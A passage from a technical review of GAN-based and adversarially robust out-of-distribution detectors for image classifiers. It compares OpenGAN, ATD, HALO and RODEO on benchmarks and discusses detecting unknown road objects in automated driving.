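| ALOCC | 0.942 | 0.938 | 0.923 | 13% |
| G2D | 0.957 | 0.951 | 0.939 | 11% |
| Old is Gold | 0.982 | 0.977 | 0.981 | 7% |

The random choice of categories makes the comparison approximate, but the order is the same in every column. In their 2022 slides, Dionelis and colleagues object that Old is Gold uses a restrictive definition of an anomaly, relies on a blurry reconstruction from a single epoch, and does not cover the space outside the data. The objection is reasonable, but they did not include either method in their experiments. It is therefore still unclear whether samples from a trained boundary generator work better than blurry reconstructions.

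In *Stabilizing Adversarially Learned One-Class Novelty Detection Using Pseudo Anomalies*, Zaheer, Lee and colleagues (2022) later added a general rule for when to stop training and extended the tests to six datasets, including some from medical diagnosis and network security.

### The conference version and FROB

The 2022 conference version of OMASGAN keeps the same four stages and reports the same leads in its abstract, 0.24 on MNIST and 0.07 on CIFAR-10. The other follow-up, *FROB* (Dionelis, Yaghoobi and Tsaftaris, 2021), instead trains a classifier on labelled images, generated boundary samples and, optionally, a few real outliers. The classifier's loss is cross-entropy plus a penalty of $-\log(1 - p)$ on the outliers. The printed formula does not specify which class $p$ refers to, but if it is the most likely one, the penalty falls from 2.41 at 91% confidence to 0.11 at 10%. Detection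 uses the maximum softmax probability.

FROB's generator $O$ keeps the distance and scattering terms but replaces the f-divergence with the classifier's confidence, much as Lee and colleagues had done. With $f$ now standing for the classifier's logits, the new term is

$$\max_l \; \mathrm{softmax}_l\big(f(O(z)) - f(x)\big).$$

The term is meant to make the classifier less confident on generated images than on normal ones. As printed, it does the opposite. If a normal image has logits of 6 and 0, a generated image with equal logits, about which the classifier is undecided, gives a value of 0.998. A generated image with the same logits as the normal image gives 0.5, the lowest possible value with two classes. The term therefore rewards generated images for matching the normal image's class probabilities.

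The reported results are nevertheless large. These are AUROCs for a CIFAR-10 classifier, with either no real outliers or 100 images from SVHN:

| OOD test data | No real outliers, no generator | No real outliers, with generator | 100 real outliers, no generator | 100 real outliers, with generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.381 | 0.865 | 0.394 | 0.846 |
| SVHN | 0.781 | 0.895 | 0.798 | 0.996 |
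| Low-frequency noise | 0.657 | 0.924 | 0.717 | 0.991 |

Using a hundred SVHN images as outliers greatly improved detection of SVHN and noise but not of CIFAR-100, the set most like the normal data. The improvement on CIFAR-100 comes almost entirely from the generator, and its size depends on a baseline that performs worse than chance. Without real or generated outliers, the loss is ordinary cross-entropy, and ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark had an AUROC of 0.880 on photographs of other objects, about the same as FROB's 0.865. The paper also gives conflicting AUROCs on low-frequency noise for training with 1,830 SVHN outliers and no generator, 0.984 in one table and 0.742 in another.

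Dionelis and colleagues also claim robustness to adversarial attacks, small changes to an OOD image that raise the classifier's confidence. They report an AUROC under attack and a guaranteed AUROC, a lower bound that holds for any attack within a fixed limit on pixel changes. Under attack, Outlier Exposure's AUROC falls from 0.924 to 0.110 on CIFAR-100. FROB's AUROC is the same to three decimals with and without the attack in every test, so the attack itself probably didn't work. Without real outliers, FROB's guaranteed AUROC is at most 0.023 on all four test sets, so the boundary samples alone provide almost no guarantee.

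## OpenGAN and ATD: discriminators that read a classifier's features

BDSG, TailGAN and OMASGAN generate whole images, so any discriminator trained on their output has to learn from raw pixels which differences matter. A classifier trained on the normal data has already learned some of this. Its second-to-last layer turns an image into a list of numbers, called features, which the last layer uses to tell the classes apart. *OpenGAN* (Kong and Ramanan, 2021) trains a GAN on these features and uses its discriminator as the detector. Its task is open-set recognition, which means classifying inputs from the known classes and rejecting everything else.

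Features are easier to generate than realistic images. A ResNet-18, a common image classifier, produces 512 features, whereas a 64 × 64 colour image has 12,288 pixel values. The discriminator also adds only about 2 MB to the classifier. However, features keep mainly the information that helped to separate the known classes. If the classifier produces the same features for a deer as for a horse, no discriminator that uses those features can distinguish them.

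Classifier features do not help in every design. *Beyond the Known* (2024) reports that in *Open Set Domain Adaptation* experiments on office objects, a discriminator built on a classifier's features scored slightly lower than an ordinary one that takes pixels as input.

### Training with generated and real outliers

Let $f(x)$ be the features of image $x$, $p$ the normal data and $p_o$ a collection of real outliers. OpenGAN trains on

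$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\log D(f(x)) + \lambda_o\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_o}\log(1 - D(f(x))) + \lambda_G\,\mathbb{E}_z\log(1 - D(G(z))).$$

The first and last terms are the ordinary GAN loss, with weight $\lambda_G$ on the generated samples, and the middle term trains the discriminator to reject real outliers too. Setting $\lambda_o = 0$ gives OpenGAN-0, an ordinary GAN on features. OpenGAN-0 uses real outliers only to choose which version of the discriminator to keep.

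The formula for the optimal discriminator shows what the real outliers add. If $q$ is the density of the generated features, and all three densities refer to feature space, the optimum is

$$D^* = \frac{p}{p + \lambda_o\,p_o + \lambda_G\,q}.$$

Suppose the generator becomes perfect, so that $q = p$. With $\lambda_G = 0.2$, the discriminator then outputs 0.83 on normal features and 0 on real outliers that do not overlap them, so it can still detect inputs like its training outliers. If it is trained without real outliers, it still outputs 0.83 on normal features, but the loss does not determine its output anywhere else.

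### Drift and the choice of checkpoint

OpenGAN-0's ability to detect real outliers fluctuates during training, and longer training does not reliably improve it. Kong and Ramanan tried keeping the last checkpoint (a saved copy of the network) and the one with the lowest training error, but neither worked. How well a checkpoint detected generated samples did not correlate with how well it detected real outliers.

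They attribute the drift to unstable training and to the GAN's equilibrium. But in the examples they show, the discriminator still easily recognises generated images, so the GAN has not reached equilibrium. A likelier cause is that most real outliers fall where there are neither normal nor generated samples, so training does not stop the discriminator's output there from changing between epochs.

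OpenGAN addresses this by testing every checkpoint on a validation set of normal data and real outliers, then keeping the best. This brings back the need for known outliers, although a small sample may be enough. For street scenes, the results on ten validation images closely matched the results on 500 test images.

### The reported results

The first experiment splits each dataset by class. For MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, six random classes are normal and the other four are OOD. For TinyImageNet, 20 classes are normal and 180 are OOD. These are average AUROCs over five splits, without training on real outliers:

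| Dataset | Maximum softmax | Nearest neighbour, features | OpenGAN-0, pixels | OpenGAN-0, features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.977 | 0.981 | 0.987 | 0.999 |
| SVHN | 0.886 | 0.888 | 0.881 | 0.988 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.757 | 0.801 | 0.971 | 0.973 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.577 | 0.692 | 0.795 | 0.907 |

Classifier features help on SVHN and TinyImageNet but make almost no difference on CIFAR-10. An ordinary GAN discriminator trained on CIFAR-10 pixels without class labels reaches an AUROC of 0.971, while OMASGAN reached only 0.71 in its leave-one-out tests on the same dataset. The way Kong and Ramanan chose the checkpoint may explain much of this gap. They describe a single validation set for this experiment and used it both to select the discriminator and to report its AUROC.

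Choosing the best checkpoint this way can inflate a score considerably. Suppose 50 independent checkpoints have AUROCs scattered around 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.10. On average, the highest AUROC among them will be about 0.82. If the scatter depends on which outliers are tested, the same checkpoint will score about 0.60 on different outliers. The other methods in the comparison used the same validation sets for tuning, but a method whose checkpoints vary this much gains more from the choice.

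In the more convincing second experiment, all 200 TinyImageNet classes are normal, and the outliers come from CIFAR-10, SVHN, MNIST or Cityscapes, a set of street photographs. The published averages include cases where the validation and test outliers come from the same dataset. Without those cases, OpenGAN-0 on features still averages 0.980. OpenGAN with real training outliers also averages 0.980, compared with 0.893 for a classifier trained on the same outliers without a generator. This is the paper's best evidence that generated features help. The pixel-based version is less reliable, and its AUROC on MNIST falls to 0.550 when the validation outliers come from CIFAR-10.

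In the third and most realistic experiment, the detector had to find pixels in Cityscapes that belong to none of 19 labelled classes. OpenGAN-0, which is trained without real outliers, had an AUROC of 0.709 when applied to features, slightly below the 0.721 of the simplest baseline, maximum softmax probability. A classifier trained on real outlier pixels reached 0.861, and adding generated features raised this to 0.885.

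### The OpenOOD benchmark

Zhang and colleagues designed OpenOOD v1.5 partly to prevent tuning on test outliers, which they say gives overoptimistic results. They name OpenGAN among the methods that had done this. Their validation outliers share no classes with the test outliers. For the two CIFAR datasets, they set aside 1,000 TinyImageNet photographs from 20 classes, and for ImageNet-200 they used 1,763 photographs from another collection. They also removed test images that showed known classes, including 1,203 from TinyImageNet.

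They trained a ResNet-18 three times on each dataset. These are the average AUROCs, with the standard deviation across runs:

| Normal data | OOD group | OpenGAN | Maximum softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 0.537 ± 0.077 | 0.880 ± 0.003 |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 0.546 ± 0.155 | 0.907 ± 0.004 |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 0.660 ± 0.013 | 0.803 ± 0.001 |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 0.679 ± 0.072 | 0.778 ± 0.004 |
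| ImageNet-200 | Near | 0.598 ± 0.034 | 0.833 ± 0.001 |
| ImageNet-200 | Far | 0.732 ± 0.041 | 0.901 ± 0.001 |

OpenGAN is worse than the baseline in every row and close to chance on CIFAR-10. Its results also vary far more between runs. The benchmark has no OpenGAN result for the full ImageNet, because the method would need substantial changes to work there.

Training on real outliers did much better on CIFAR-10, where Outlier Exposure reached an AUROC of 0.948 on the near group and 0.960 on the far group. But on ImageNet-200, its far-group AUROC was 0.890, below that of the maximum softmax probability. Zhang and colleagues conclude that real outliers help mainly when they resemble the test outliers. Most detectors also tend to flag known objects when the style is unfamiliar or the image is corrupted. When the benchmark counted such images as normal, near-group AUROC on the full ImageNet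 fell by more than 0.10 for most methods.

### What could explain the gap

In the same benchmark, a detector that measures the distance to the nearest normal features reached 0.906 and 0.930 on CIFAR-10. The features therefore contained enough information, but OpenGAN's discriminator failed to use it. Both papers used a ResNet-18, so classifier size does not explain the difference.

Reusing the validation set can explain the high scores in the first experiment but not those in the second, where the validation and test outliers came from different datasets. The second test may still have been easier because digits and street scenes look unlike most TinyImageNet photographs, and because enlarging the CIFAR-10 images from 32 × 32 to 64 × 64 pixels adds blur that a detector could learn to recognise.

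Another possible cause is how OpenGAN uses batch normalisation when scoring images. This operation subtracts an average from each of the discriminator's internal values and rescales the result. In training mode, that average comes from the current batch of images, whereas in test mode it comes from statistics stored during training. Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022), in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, point out that OpenGAN is scored in training mode, which leaks information between images. Suppose an internal value is 1 for normal images and 3 for OOD images. In a batch with equal numbers of each, subtracting the average gives −1 and +1. In a batch of only OOD images, it gives 0 for all of them. An image's score therefore depends on which others are tested with it, and batches in deployment are not guaranteed to contain a helpful mixture.

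When Azizmalayeri and colleagues ran OpenGAN according to its instructions, it reached an average AUROC of 0.971 for CIFAR-10 and 0.958 for CIFAR-100. They used SVHN images to choose the checkpoint and tested on eight other datasets, so tuning on the test outliers cannot explain these scores. Training mode, easier test data, or the real training outliers they also had available could each explain them, but the comparisons differ in too many ways to isolate one cause.

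Two papers suggest that the choice of classifier also matters. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compares 21 detectors on 56 classifiers. With near-OOD data left out, the particular pairing of classifier and detector accounted for 33% of the variance in AUROC, and the type of OOD data for only 7%. *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (2026) tunes ReAct, a detector that caps unusually large features. Tuning on random noise gave the best result on four of five test sets with a ResNet-50, while adversarial noise was best on four of five with a MobileNet-V2. Outliers that lead to a good setting for one classifier may therefore lead to a poor one for another, which is a concern for any method that relies on outliers as heavily as OpenGAN does.

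### Small changes that fool a detector

The OpenGAN tests don't include adversarial attacks, which alter images to deceive the detector. These attacks can make the detector classify an OOD image as normal, as in FROB's tests, or a normal image as OOD. Experiments with such attacks usually change each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, about 3% of the range, which barely affects how the image looks.

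Such small changes work because an attack chooses them to move the detector's score in the same direction. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, and each weight has a magnitude of 0.01. Random changes of 8/255 to each value mostly cancel and typically move the score by about 0.02. If every change moves the score in the same direction, the total is 0.96. Neural networks are not linear, but they often behave almost linearly under changes this small.

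AUROC can fall below 0.5 under attack because the attacker can reverse the order of the scores. The hardest case for the detector is when the attacker alters both in-distribution and out-of-distribution images, which moves their scores towards each other.

Azizmalayeri and colleagues found that earlier evaluations used attacks that were too weak. Some attacks made only very small changes, and others targeted the classifier's label instead of the detector's score. OSAD, an earlier defence, had an AUROC of 0.813 when they attacked its labels in normal images, but 0.544 when they attacked its detection score.

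### How ATD works

Their own method, the Adversarially Trained Discriminator (ATD), adds protection to OpenGAN in two places. The first is the feature extractor, a classifier with its last layer removed. They train this classifier on altered images by a method called HAT, which tries to limit the loss of accuracy on unaltered ones. Its features should then change little when an attacker changes the image. The extractor stays fixed while the GAN trains on

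$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\log \min_{\delta} D(f(x + \delta)) + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_o}\log\big(1 - \max_{\delta} D(f(x + \delta))\big) + (1 - \alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_z\log(1 - D(G(z))),$$

where $\delta$ is any change within the limit. The discriminator thus learns from the most abnormal-looking version of each normal image and the most normal-looking version of each real outlier. The outliers are photographs of food, $\alpha$ is 0.5, and SVHN images select the checkpoint.

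The generated features receive no such alteration, because the generator already trains to fool the discriminator. This argument is incomplete, because an attacker can only reach features that a slightly altered image can produce, while the generator can output any feature vector within its range, so the two explore different points. Azizmalayeri and colleagues also expect an ideal generator to cover a broad range of OOD data, but in theory an ideal generator trained without real outliers copies the normal data, as in an ordinary GAN.

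### ATD's results with and without attack

The table gives average AUROCs over eight OOD datasets, including digits, scenes, birds and flowers. "Distance" means the distance from an image's features to the nearest class. ALOE is a form of Outlier Exposure that trains on altered images.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, no attack | Normal images attacked | OOD images attacked | Both attacked | CIFAR-100, no attack | CIFAR-100, both attacked |
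|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenGAN, pixels | 0.818 | 0.000 | 0.008 | 0.000 | 0.767 | 0.000 |
| OpenGAN, features | 0.971 | 0.473 | 0.425 | 0.266 | 0.958 | 0.088 |
| Vision transformer, distance | 0.995 | 0.136 | 0.495 | 0.000 | 0.951 | 0.000 |
| ALOE, maximum softmax | 0.843 | 0.664 | 0.538 | 0.287 | 0.701 | 0.127 |
| HAT classifier, distance | 0.789 | 0.572 | 0.586 | 0.369 | 0.810 | 0.363 |
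| ATD | 0.943 | 0.837 | 0.862 | 0.693 | 0.877 | 0.553 |

A large pretrained vision transformer is the best detector when there is no attack, but it fails completely when the attacker alters both in-distribution and out-of-distribution images. ATD keeps an AUROC of 0.693 on CIFAR-10, even though it was tested against a 100-step attack and the other detectors against only a 10-step one. At that AUROC, ATD still misranks about three in ten pairs of one in-distribution and one out-of-distribution image.

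An ablation on CIFAR-10 shows that the feature extractor matters most. Replacing it with an ordinary classifier lowered the AUROC from 0.693 to 0.029 when both in-distribution and out-of-distribution images were attacked. Training the discriminator in the ordinary way lowered it to 0.511, and generating images instead of features lowered it to 0.560. None of these runs removed the generator, so they do not show whether ATD needs one.

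### An independent retest

In *HALO*, Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie (2025) retested ATD on the six OOD datasets that OpenOOD uses for CIFAR-10. Without an attack, ATD's AUROC ranged from 0.801 on CIFAR-100 to 0.996 on MNIST. When both in-distribution and OOD images were attacked, its AUROC was 0.955 on MNIST but fell to between 0.350 and 0.460 on the other five datasets.

On those five, ATD averaged 0.396 with both attacked. TRADES, which trains robust classifiers without outliers or a generator, averaged 0.486. The original average of 0.693 therefore depended on the test data, the training set-up or both. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest that unstable GAN training made ATD overfit to MNIST. This explanation is odd because ATD did not train on MNIST, but its results are uneven across datasets.

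HALO, their own method, has no generator. It adds a penalty to Outlier Exposure, for both normal images and outliers, on the change in class probabilities that the worst small alteration causes:

$$\max_{\delta}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,P_\theta(\cdot \mid x + \delta)\big).$$

In a two-dimensional test, penalising this change only for normal data did not protect the outliers, and penalising it only for outliers did not protect the normal data. HALO averaged 0.588 across the five datasets when both normal data and outliers were attacked. Without an attack, it reached 0.834 on CIFAR-100 images, compared with 0.906 for ordinary Outlier Exposure, so the protection still reduces accuracy somewhat in normal use.

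### RODEO: training outliers close to the data

How well robust detectors work also depends on which outliers they are trained on. Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues (*RODEO*, 2025) replaced the TinyImageNet outliers used to train ATD and ALOE with house numbers, digits or noise. Both detectors became worse at telling CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, especially under attack.

They explain this with a Gaussian example. Suppose normal data have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, test outliers have mean 4 with the same spread, and an attacker can move any point by 0.5. If the training outliers are also centred at 4, the best boundary lies at 2, and the detector misses about 7% of attacked outliers. If the training outliers are centred at 8, the boundary moves to 4 and the detector misses 69%. They also show that training outliers on only one side of the data leave the opposite side unprotected, while outliers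 spread around a sphere protect every side. Both results apply only to very simple data.

RODEO makes its outliers with a diffusion model, which alters normal images towards related but different labels, such as from "screw" to "nail". A classifier with a reject class then trains on altered versions of the normal images and these outliers. Mirzaei and colleagues compared several sources of outliers using the same detector, with one class at a time as normal. The figures are AUROCs with both kinds of image attacked:

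| Training outliers | CIFAR-10 | MNIST | Head CT scans | Average over six datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.152 | 0.116 | 0.005 | 0.071 |
| Low-density samples from a pretrained GAN | 0.380 | 0.583 | 0.014 | 0.294 |
| ImageNet photographs | 0.693 | 0.428 | 0.013 | 0.365 |
| RODEO | 0.702 | 0.946 | 0.686 | 0.656 |

On CIFAR-10, real photographs did almost as well as RODEO's outliers because the photographs already resemble the normal data. RODEO's advantage was large for digits and medical scans, which ImageNet photographs do not resemble. The GAN samples beat noise but fell well short of RODEO, even on CIFAR-10. RODEO needs a text label for the normal data and an image–text model trained on 67 million examples.

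RODEO's lead over ATD depends on the test. Under attack, with CIFAR-10 as the normal data and other datasets as OOD, RODEO scores 0.695 and ATD 0.691. With CIFAR-100 as the normal data, RODEO scores 0.647 and ATD 0.548. When random CIFAR-10 classes are the outliers, ATD scores 0.490 even without an attack, while RODEO scores 0.796. OpenGAN had reported 0.973 on a similar split. The ATD and RODEO teams overlap, so HALO is the more independent check on ATD.

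### Newer detectors

Detectors built on pretrained models are still vulnerable to adversarial attacks. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) tests a detector that compares an image with a few normal examples. An attack reduced the detector's AUROC on three sets of industrial photographs from above 0.75 to between 0.21 and 0.34. With a defence and four normal examples, the AUROC recovered to between 0.59 and 0.76.

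*TriScore* (2026) combines three scores from an already trained classifier, so it needs no generator or retraining. It had the best AUROC in 27 of 40 combinations of attack and classifier, and its AUROC under attack never fell below 0.62. These figures come from its own test protocol, so they are not directly comparable with ATD's or HALO's.

AUROC can also understate the damage from an attack. In *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025), doubling the attack's usual limit to 16 steps per pixel value lowered a robust detector's AUROC by only 6.72% but doubled its FPR95. The rise in FPR95 would matter much more than the drop in AUROC for a system that has to work at a fixed threshold.

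## Detecting unknown road objects in automated driving

Nitsch and colleagues, who give the example of a deer that a classifier labels "car", adapted Lee and colleagues' joint training to images of road users. They tested the GAN and a distance score separately and together, so their results show how much each one helps.

### What a vehicle needs from a detector

An out-of-distribution detector lets a vehicle drive normally and change its behaviour only when the detector flags an input. Without a way to identify unreliable classifications, the vehicle has to drive cautiously all the time. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) distinguishes between continuing with reduced capabilities after a fault and carrying out a minimum-risk manoeuvre, such as stopping in a safe place.

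A warning is useful only if the fallback works. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a monitor that predicts when a car will be unable to complete its planned drive. Most of the remaining failures happened after the fallback had started, because dense traffic or a tight layout left too little room to recover.

Nitsch and colleagues wanted a detector that adds no computation at run time and needs no collected OOD data. The first condition rules out Monte Carlo dropout, a common way to estimate uncertainty, which classifies the same image many times with different parts of the network randomly switched off. Their comparison used 100 passes. If the passes ran one after another at 5 milliseconds each, classifying an image would take half a second. A car at 50 km/h travels about 7 metres in that time.

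### Training with the GAN, scoring without it

Training follows the same loop as Lee's method, but the KL term, as printed, is the reverse divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(P_\theta \,\|\, \mathcal{U})$. Sricharan and Srivastava avoided this form for their classifier because it barely corrects the most confident mistakes.

The original GAN was unstable on automotive images, which are much larger. A KITTI image patch of 192 × 256 pixels has 147,456 colour values, compared with 3,072 in a CIFAR-10 image. Nitsch and colleagues therefore made several changes:

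- The discriminator has fewer convolutional layers, with larger 5 × 5 filters.
- Dropout replaces batch normalisation in the discriminator.
- The generator has an added fully connected layer, which made it train faster, and also uses 5 × 5 filters.

They chose these changes by trial and error and suggest that larger filters may suit larger images.

After training, they discard the generator and discriminator and prepare the distance score:

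1. Run the training images through the classifier and collect their logits.
2. Fit a Gaussian to the logits of each class, with mean $\mu_c$ and covariance $\Sigma_c$.
3. For a new image with logits $x$, find the most probable class $c$ and compare $x$ with that class's Gaussian.
4. Flag the image if the match is worse than a threshold.

They tested two comparisons, cosine similarity and Mahalanobis distance:

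$$\mathrm{cos}(x, \mu_c) = \frac{x \cdot \mu_c}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert\mu_c\rVert}, \qquad d_c(x) = \sqrt{(x - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma_c^{-1}(x - \mu_c)}$$

Cosine similarity measures only whether the two vectors point in the same direction, while Mahalanobis distance also accounts for how widely each class's logits spread. If the logits are Gaussian, $d_c^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution, which converts the distance into a probability. With four classes, 95% of normal images should have a $d_c^2$ below 9.49. Both calculations take much less time than running the classifier.

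A distance score can distinguish images that get the same softmax confidence, as the logits from the first section show. Suppose the mean logits for cars are 6, 3, 1 and 0. An image with these logits has a softmax confidence of 94% and a cosine similarity of 1 to the mean. An image with logits of −4, −7, −9 and −10 has the same confidence, but its cosine similarity is −0.51.

Cosine similarity has its own weakness because it ignores the length of the vector. Logits of 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0 also score a perfect 1, although the classifier assigns "car" a probability of only 35%. The GAN trains the classifier to make low-confidence predictions on unfamiliar images, but this score can fail to reflect that low confidence.

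### Separating the two gains

The normal data were four classes of road user from KITTI, a German driving dataset, and ten classes of object from nuScenes, recorded in Boston and Singapore. The OOD data were the ImageNet test images. AUPR is the area under the precision–recall curve, with normal images as the positive class for AUPR-in and OOD images as the positive class for AUPR-out. All figures are percentages.

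| Normal data | Training | Score | AUPR-in | AUPR-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | Ordinary | Maximum softmax | 62.1 | 86.4 |
| KITTI | Ordinary | Mahalanobis | 76.1 | 65.2 |
| KITTI | Ordinary | Cosine | 81.3 | 80.1 |
| KITTI | With GAN | Maximum softmax | 79.0 | 94.7 |
| KITTI | With GAN | Mahalanobis | 76.4 | 60.7 |
| KITTI | With GAN | Cosine | 89.9 | 90.3 |
| nuScenes | Ordinary | Maximum softmax | 64.5 | 81.7 |
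| nuScenes | Ordinary | Mahalanobis | 65.9 | 64.4 |
| nuScenes | Ordinary | Cosine | 88.8 | 82.8 |
| nuScenes | With GAN | Maximum softmax | 75.0 | 90.6 |
| nuScenes | With GAN | Mahalanobis | 67.0 | 63.7 |
| nuScenes | With GAN | Cosine | 91.5 | 87.9 |

Cosine similarity improves AUPR-in more than the GAN does. Switching an ordinary classifier from softmax to cosine similarity raises AUPR-in by 19.2 points on KITTI and 24.3 on nuScenes. Adding the GAN but keeping softmax raises it by 16.8 and 10.5 points. If the classifier already uses cosine similarity, the GAN adds only 8.5 and 2.7 points.

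The results differ for AUPR-out. The GAN improves it by 5 to 10 points with either softmax or cosine similarity, whereas switching to cosine similarity lowers it in three of the four comparisons. The GAN with plain softmax, Lee's original method, has the best AUPR-out on both datasets. Nitsch and colleagues treat AUPR-in as the central measure, but a fallback depends on finding the unknown objects, which AUPR-out measures more directly.

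Accuracy on the known classes hardly changed, falling from 94.1% to 93.3% on KITTI and rising from 88.6% to 88.9% on nuScenes. The tables do not report variation between training runs, so the 2.7-point gain on nuScenes could be due to chance. No experiment used noise or real outliers instead of the generated images, so the results do not show that the outliers have to come from a GAN.

A third measure, detection accuracy, is the share of images sorted correctly at the best possible threshold. On KITTI, three scores have the same detection accuracy, 84.61%. Most likely, 84.61% of the test images came from ImageNet, and the best threshold for these three scores flagged every image as unknown. If so, the 51.98% listed for ordinary softmax must be an error, since flagging every image would do better. It would also mean that unknown objects outnumbered known ones by more than five to one in the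 test, whereas they are rare on the road.

### ImageNet as a stand-in for unknown objects

The ImageNet test set contains some cars and other known objects, which Nitsch and colleagues could not easily remove because the images have no public labels. They argue that the overlap is small and the same for every method, and suggest that it explains the lower AUPR-out of cosine similarity. This explanation is possible, but they did not check a sample of the images by hand.

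A bigger problem is that ImageNet differs from driving data in much more than its objects. KITTI patches come from a camera mounted on a car, so they share its lens, height and typical lighting. ImageNet photographs come from many cameras and usually show a subject the photographer chose. A detector could separate the two sets well by recognising the camera. Ahmed and Courville's warning about tests that use two different datasets applies fully here.

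The paper also shows three individual road users. With nuScenes as the normal data, the softmax and cosine similarity detectors both accept a new car and flag a beer bike, a pedal-powered bar found in some German cities. Only cosine similarity flags a Viennese horse-drawn carriage, which the softmax detector accepts as a car. These road users are much better test objects than ImageNet photographs, but only two of them are unknown, and the threshold was the one that worked best on ImageNet.

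Holding out one KITTI class, such as cyclists, would have kept the camera the same. Later benchmarks for LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses, similarly limit sensor differences between known and unknown objects. *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection* (2024) uses objects recorded in nuScenes but excluded from its official detection classes. *Learning to Identify Out-of-Distribution Objects for 3D LiDAR Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) inserts artificial objects into real scans and adjusts their points to match the sensor. *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (2025) warns that a model may learn to recognise the artificial look of inserted objects.

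### False alarms when unknown objects are rare

If a vehicle classifies 10,000 objects, of which 100 are OOD, a detector whose threshold accepts 95% of normal objects would wrongly flag 495 of the 9,900 normal ones. In Lee and colleagues' tests on LSUN photographs, the GAN-trained classifiers caught 39.1% of OOD images with CIFAR-10 as the normal data and 98.9% with SVHN. At the CIFAR-10 rate, the vehicle's detector would catch about 39 of the 100 unknown objects, and only 7% of its alarms would be genuine. At the SVHN rate, it would catch about 99, and 17% of its alarms would be genuine.

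In general, if a share $\pi$ of inputs is OOD, and the detector catches a share $r$ of them and wrongly flags a share $f$ of normal inputs, then

$$\text{share of alarms that are genuine} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1 - \pi) f}.$$

Even if a detector caught every unknown object, only 17% of its alarms would be genuine, because the 495 false alarms would remain. If only one object in 10,000 were unknown, about one alarm in 500 would be genuine. Accepting 99.9% of normal objects instead of 95% would cut the false alarms in the original example to about 10. If the detector still caught 39 unknown objects, 80% of its alarms would be genuine, but a detector usually catches fewer unknown objects when it is set to accept more normal ones.

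A false alarm that makes a car brake suddenly can be dangerous. As future work, Nitsch and colleagues suggest using the detector to search recorded drives for rare objects, such as a truck tyre on a motorway, to add to the training data. False alarms matter less in that search. If 7% of flagged images show something new, compared with 1% of all images, a person checking only the flagged images finds new objects seven times as fast as someone checking every image.

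The threshold should be set on normal data not used in training. For example, in *Fed-DTCN*, which detects attacks on networks of connected devices, each device sets its threshold on held-out harmless traffic to meet a target false-alarm rate, without using any attack data.

Very low false-alarm rates are hard to verify. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) tests monitors that predict collisions rather than unknown objects. Its best monitor detected 34% to 54% of collision episodes, depending on the driving software, with one false alarm every two minutes, and 71% to 84% with one every 30 seconds. One false alarm per hour would be more realistic for everyday use, but the nuScenes validation data contain only 50 minutes of driving, too little to measure that rate.

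### Changing the camera or the city

Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets*, tested Mahalanobis distance on whole street scenes, without using a GAN. They used three networks that assign a class to every pixel, all trained on Cityscapes, and rejected pixels whose outputs were far from the Gaussian of the predicted class. Their example safety requirement was a risk of at most 15% while keeping at least half of the pixels, where risk is one minus the intersection over union of the predicted and true areas.

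The ranges cover the three networks:

| Test data | AUC of the distance score | Pixels kept at 15% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, new cities | 0.88–0.89 | 98–99% |
| KITTI-360, Germany | 0.72–0.79 | 46–93% |
| A2D2, Germany | 0.61–0.69 | 0–43% |
| BDD100K, United States | 0.61–0.73 | under 1% |
| BDD100K, Israel | 0.54–0.69 | under 1% |

All four datasets contain the same 19 classes, so unfamiliar kinds of object cannot explain most of this decline. Henriksson and colleagues attribute it mainly to differences in camera position and labelling. On the American images, even the best network had a risk of 28.6% when it kept half of its pixels. These are also best-case results, because the researchers tried 60 thresholds on each image separately, which a moving vehicle could not do.

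If a new camera and location can disrupt a distance score on familiar classes, a good result on the ImageNet test may partly reflect the change of camera. A detector set up in one city might also raise far more alarms in another.

### Objects that the vehicle never notices

Nitsch and colleagues' classifier receives image patches already cropped around an object. In a vehicle, an object detector first has to find the object, but it usually learns to treat anything outside its known classes as background. In *FindMeIfYouCan*, Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) reported that a detector trained on BDD100K found nothing in up to 59% of the OOD images in the standard benchmark for OOD object detection. The benchmark's AUROC ignores these images because there is no detection to score.

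They removed OOD images that contained known classes, such as people, and counted how many labelled unknown objects each method found. For RT-DETR, a recent detector trained on BDD100K, scoring detections by Mahalanobis distance gave an AUROC of 0.991 on one set of everyday photographs and 0.997 on another. Despite these almost perfect scores, the system found only 25% of the unknown objects in the first set and 15% in the second.

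Boundary samples can help with this only if they also train the detector to locate objects. In *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*, Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026) used Stable Diffusion, a text-to image generator that is not a GAN, to paint unusual objects into street photographs, then trained a detector to find them as one extra class. The method adds no separate scoring stage at run time and needs no real OOD data, so it meets both of Nitsch and colleagues' conditions.

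They compared it with VOS's feature-based outliers on real photographs of unusual objects and obstacles:

| Test set | Method | Objects found | Objects missed | False alarms |
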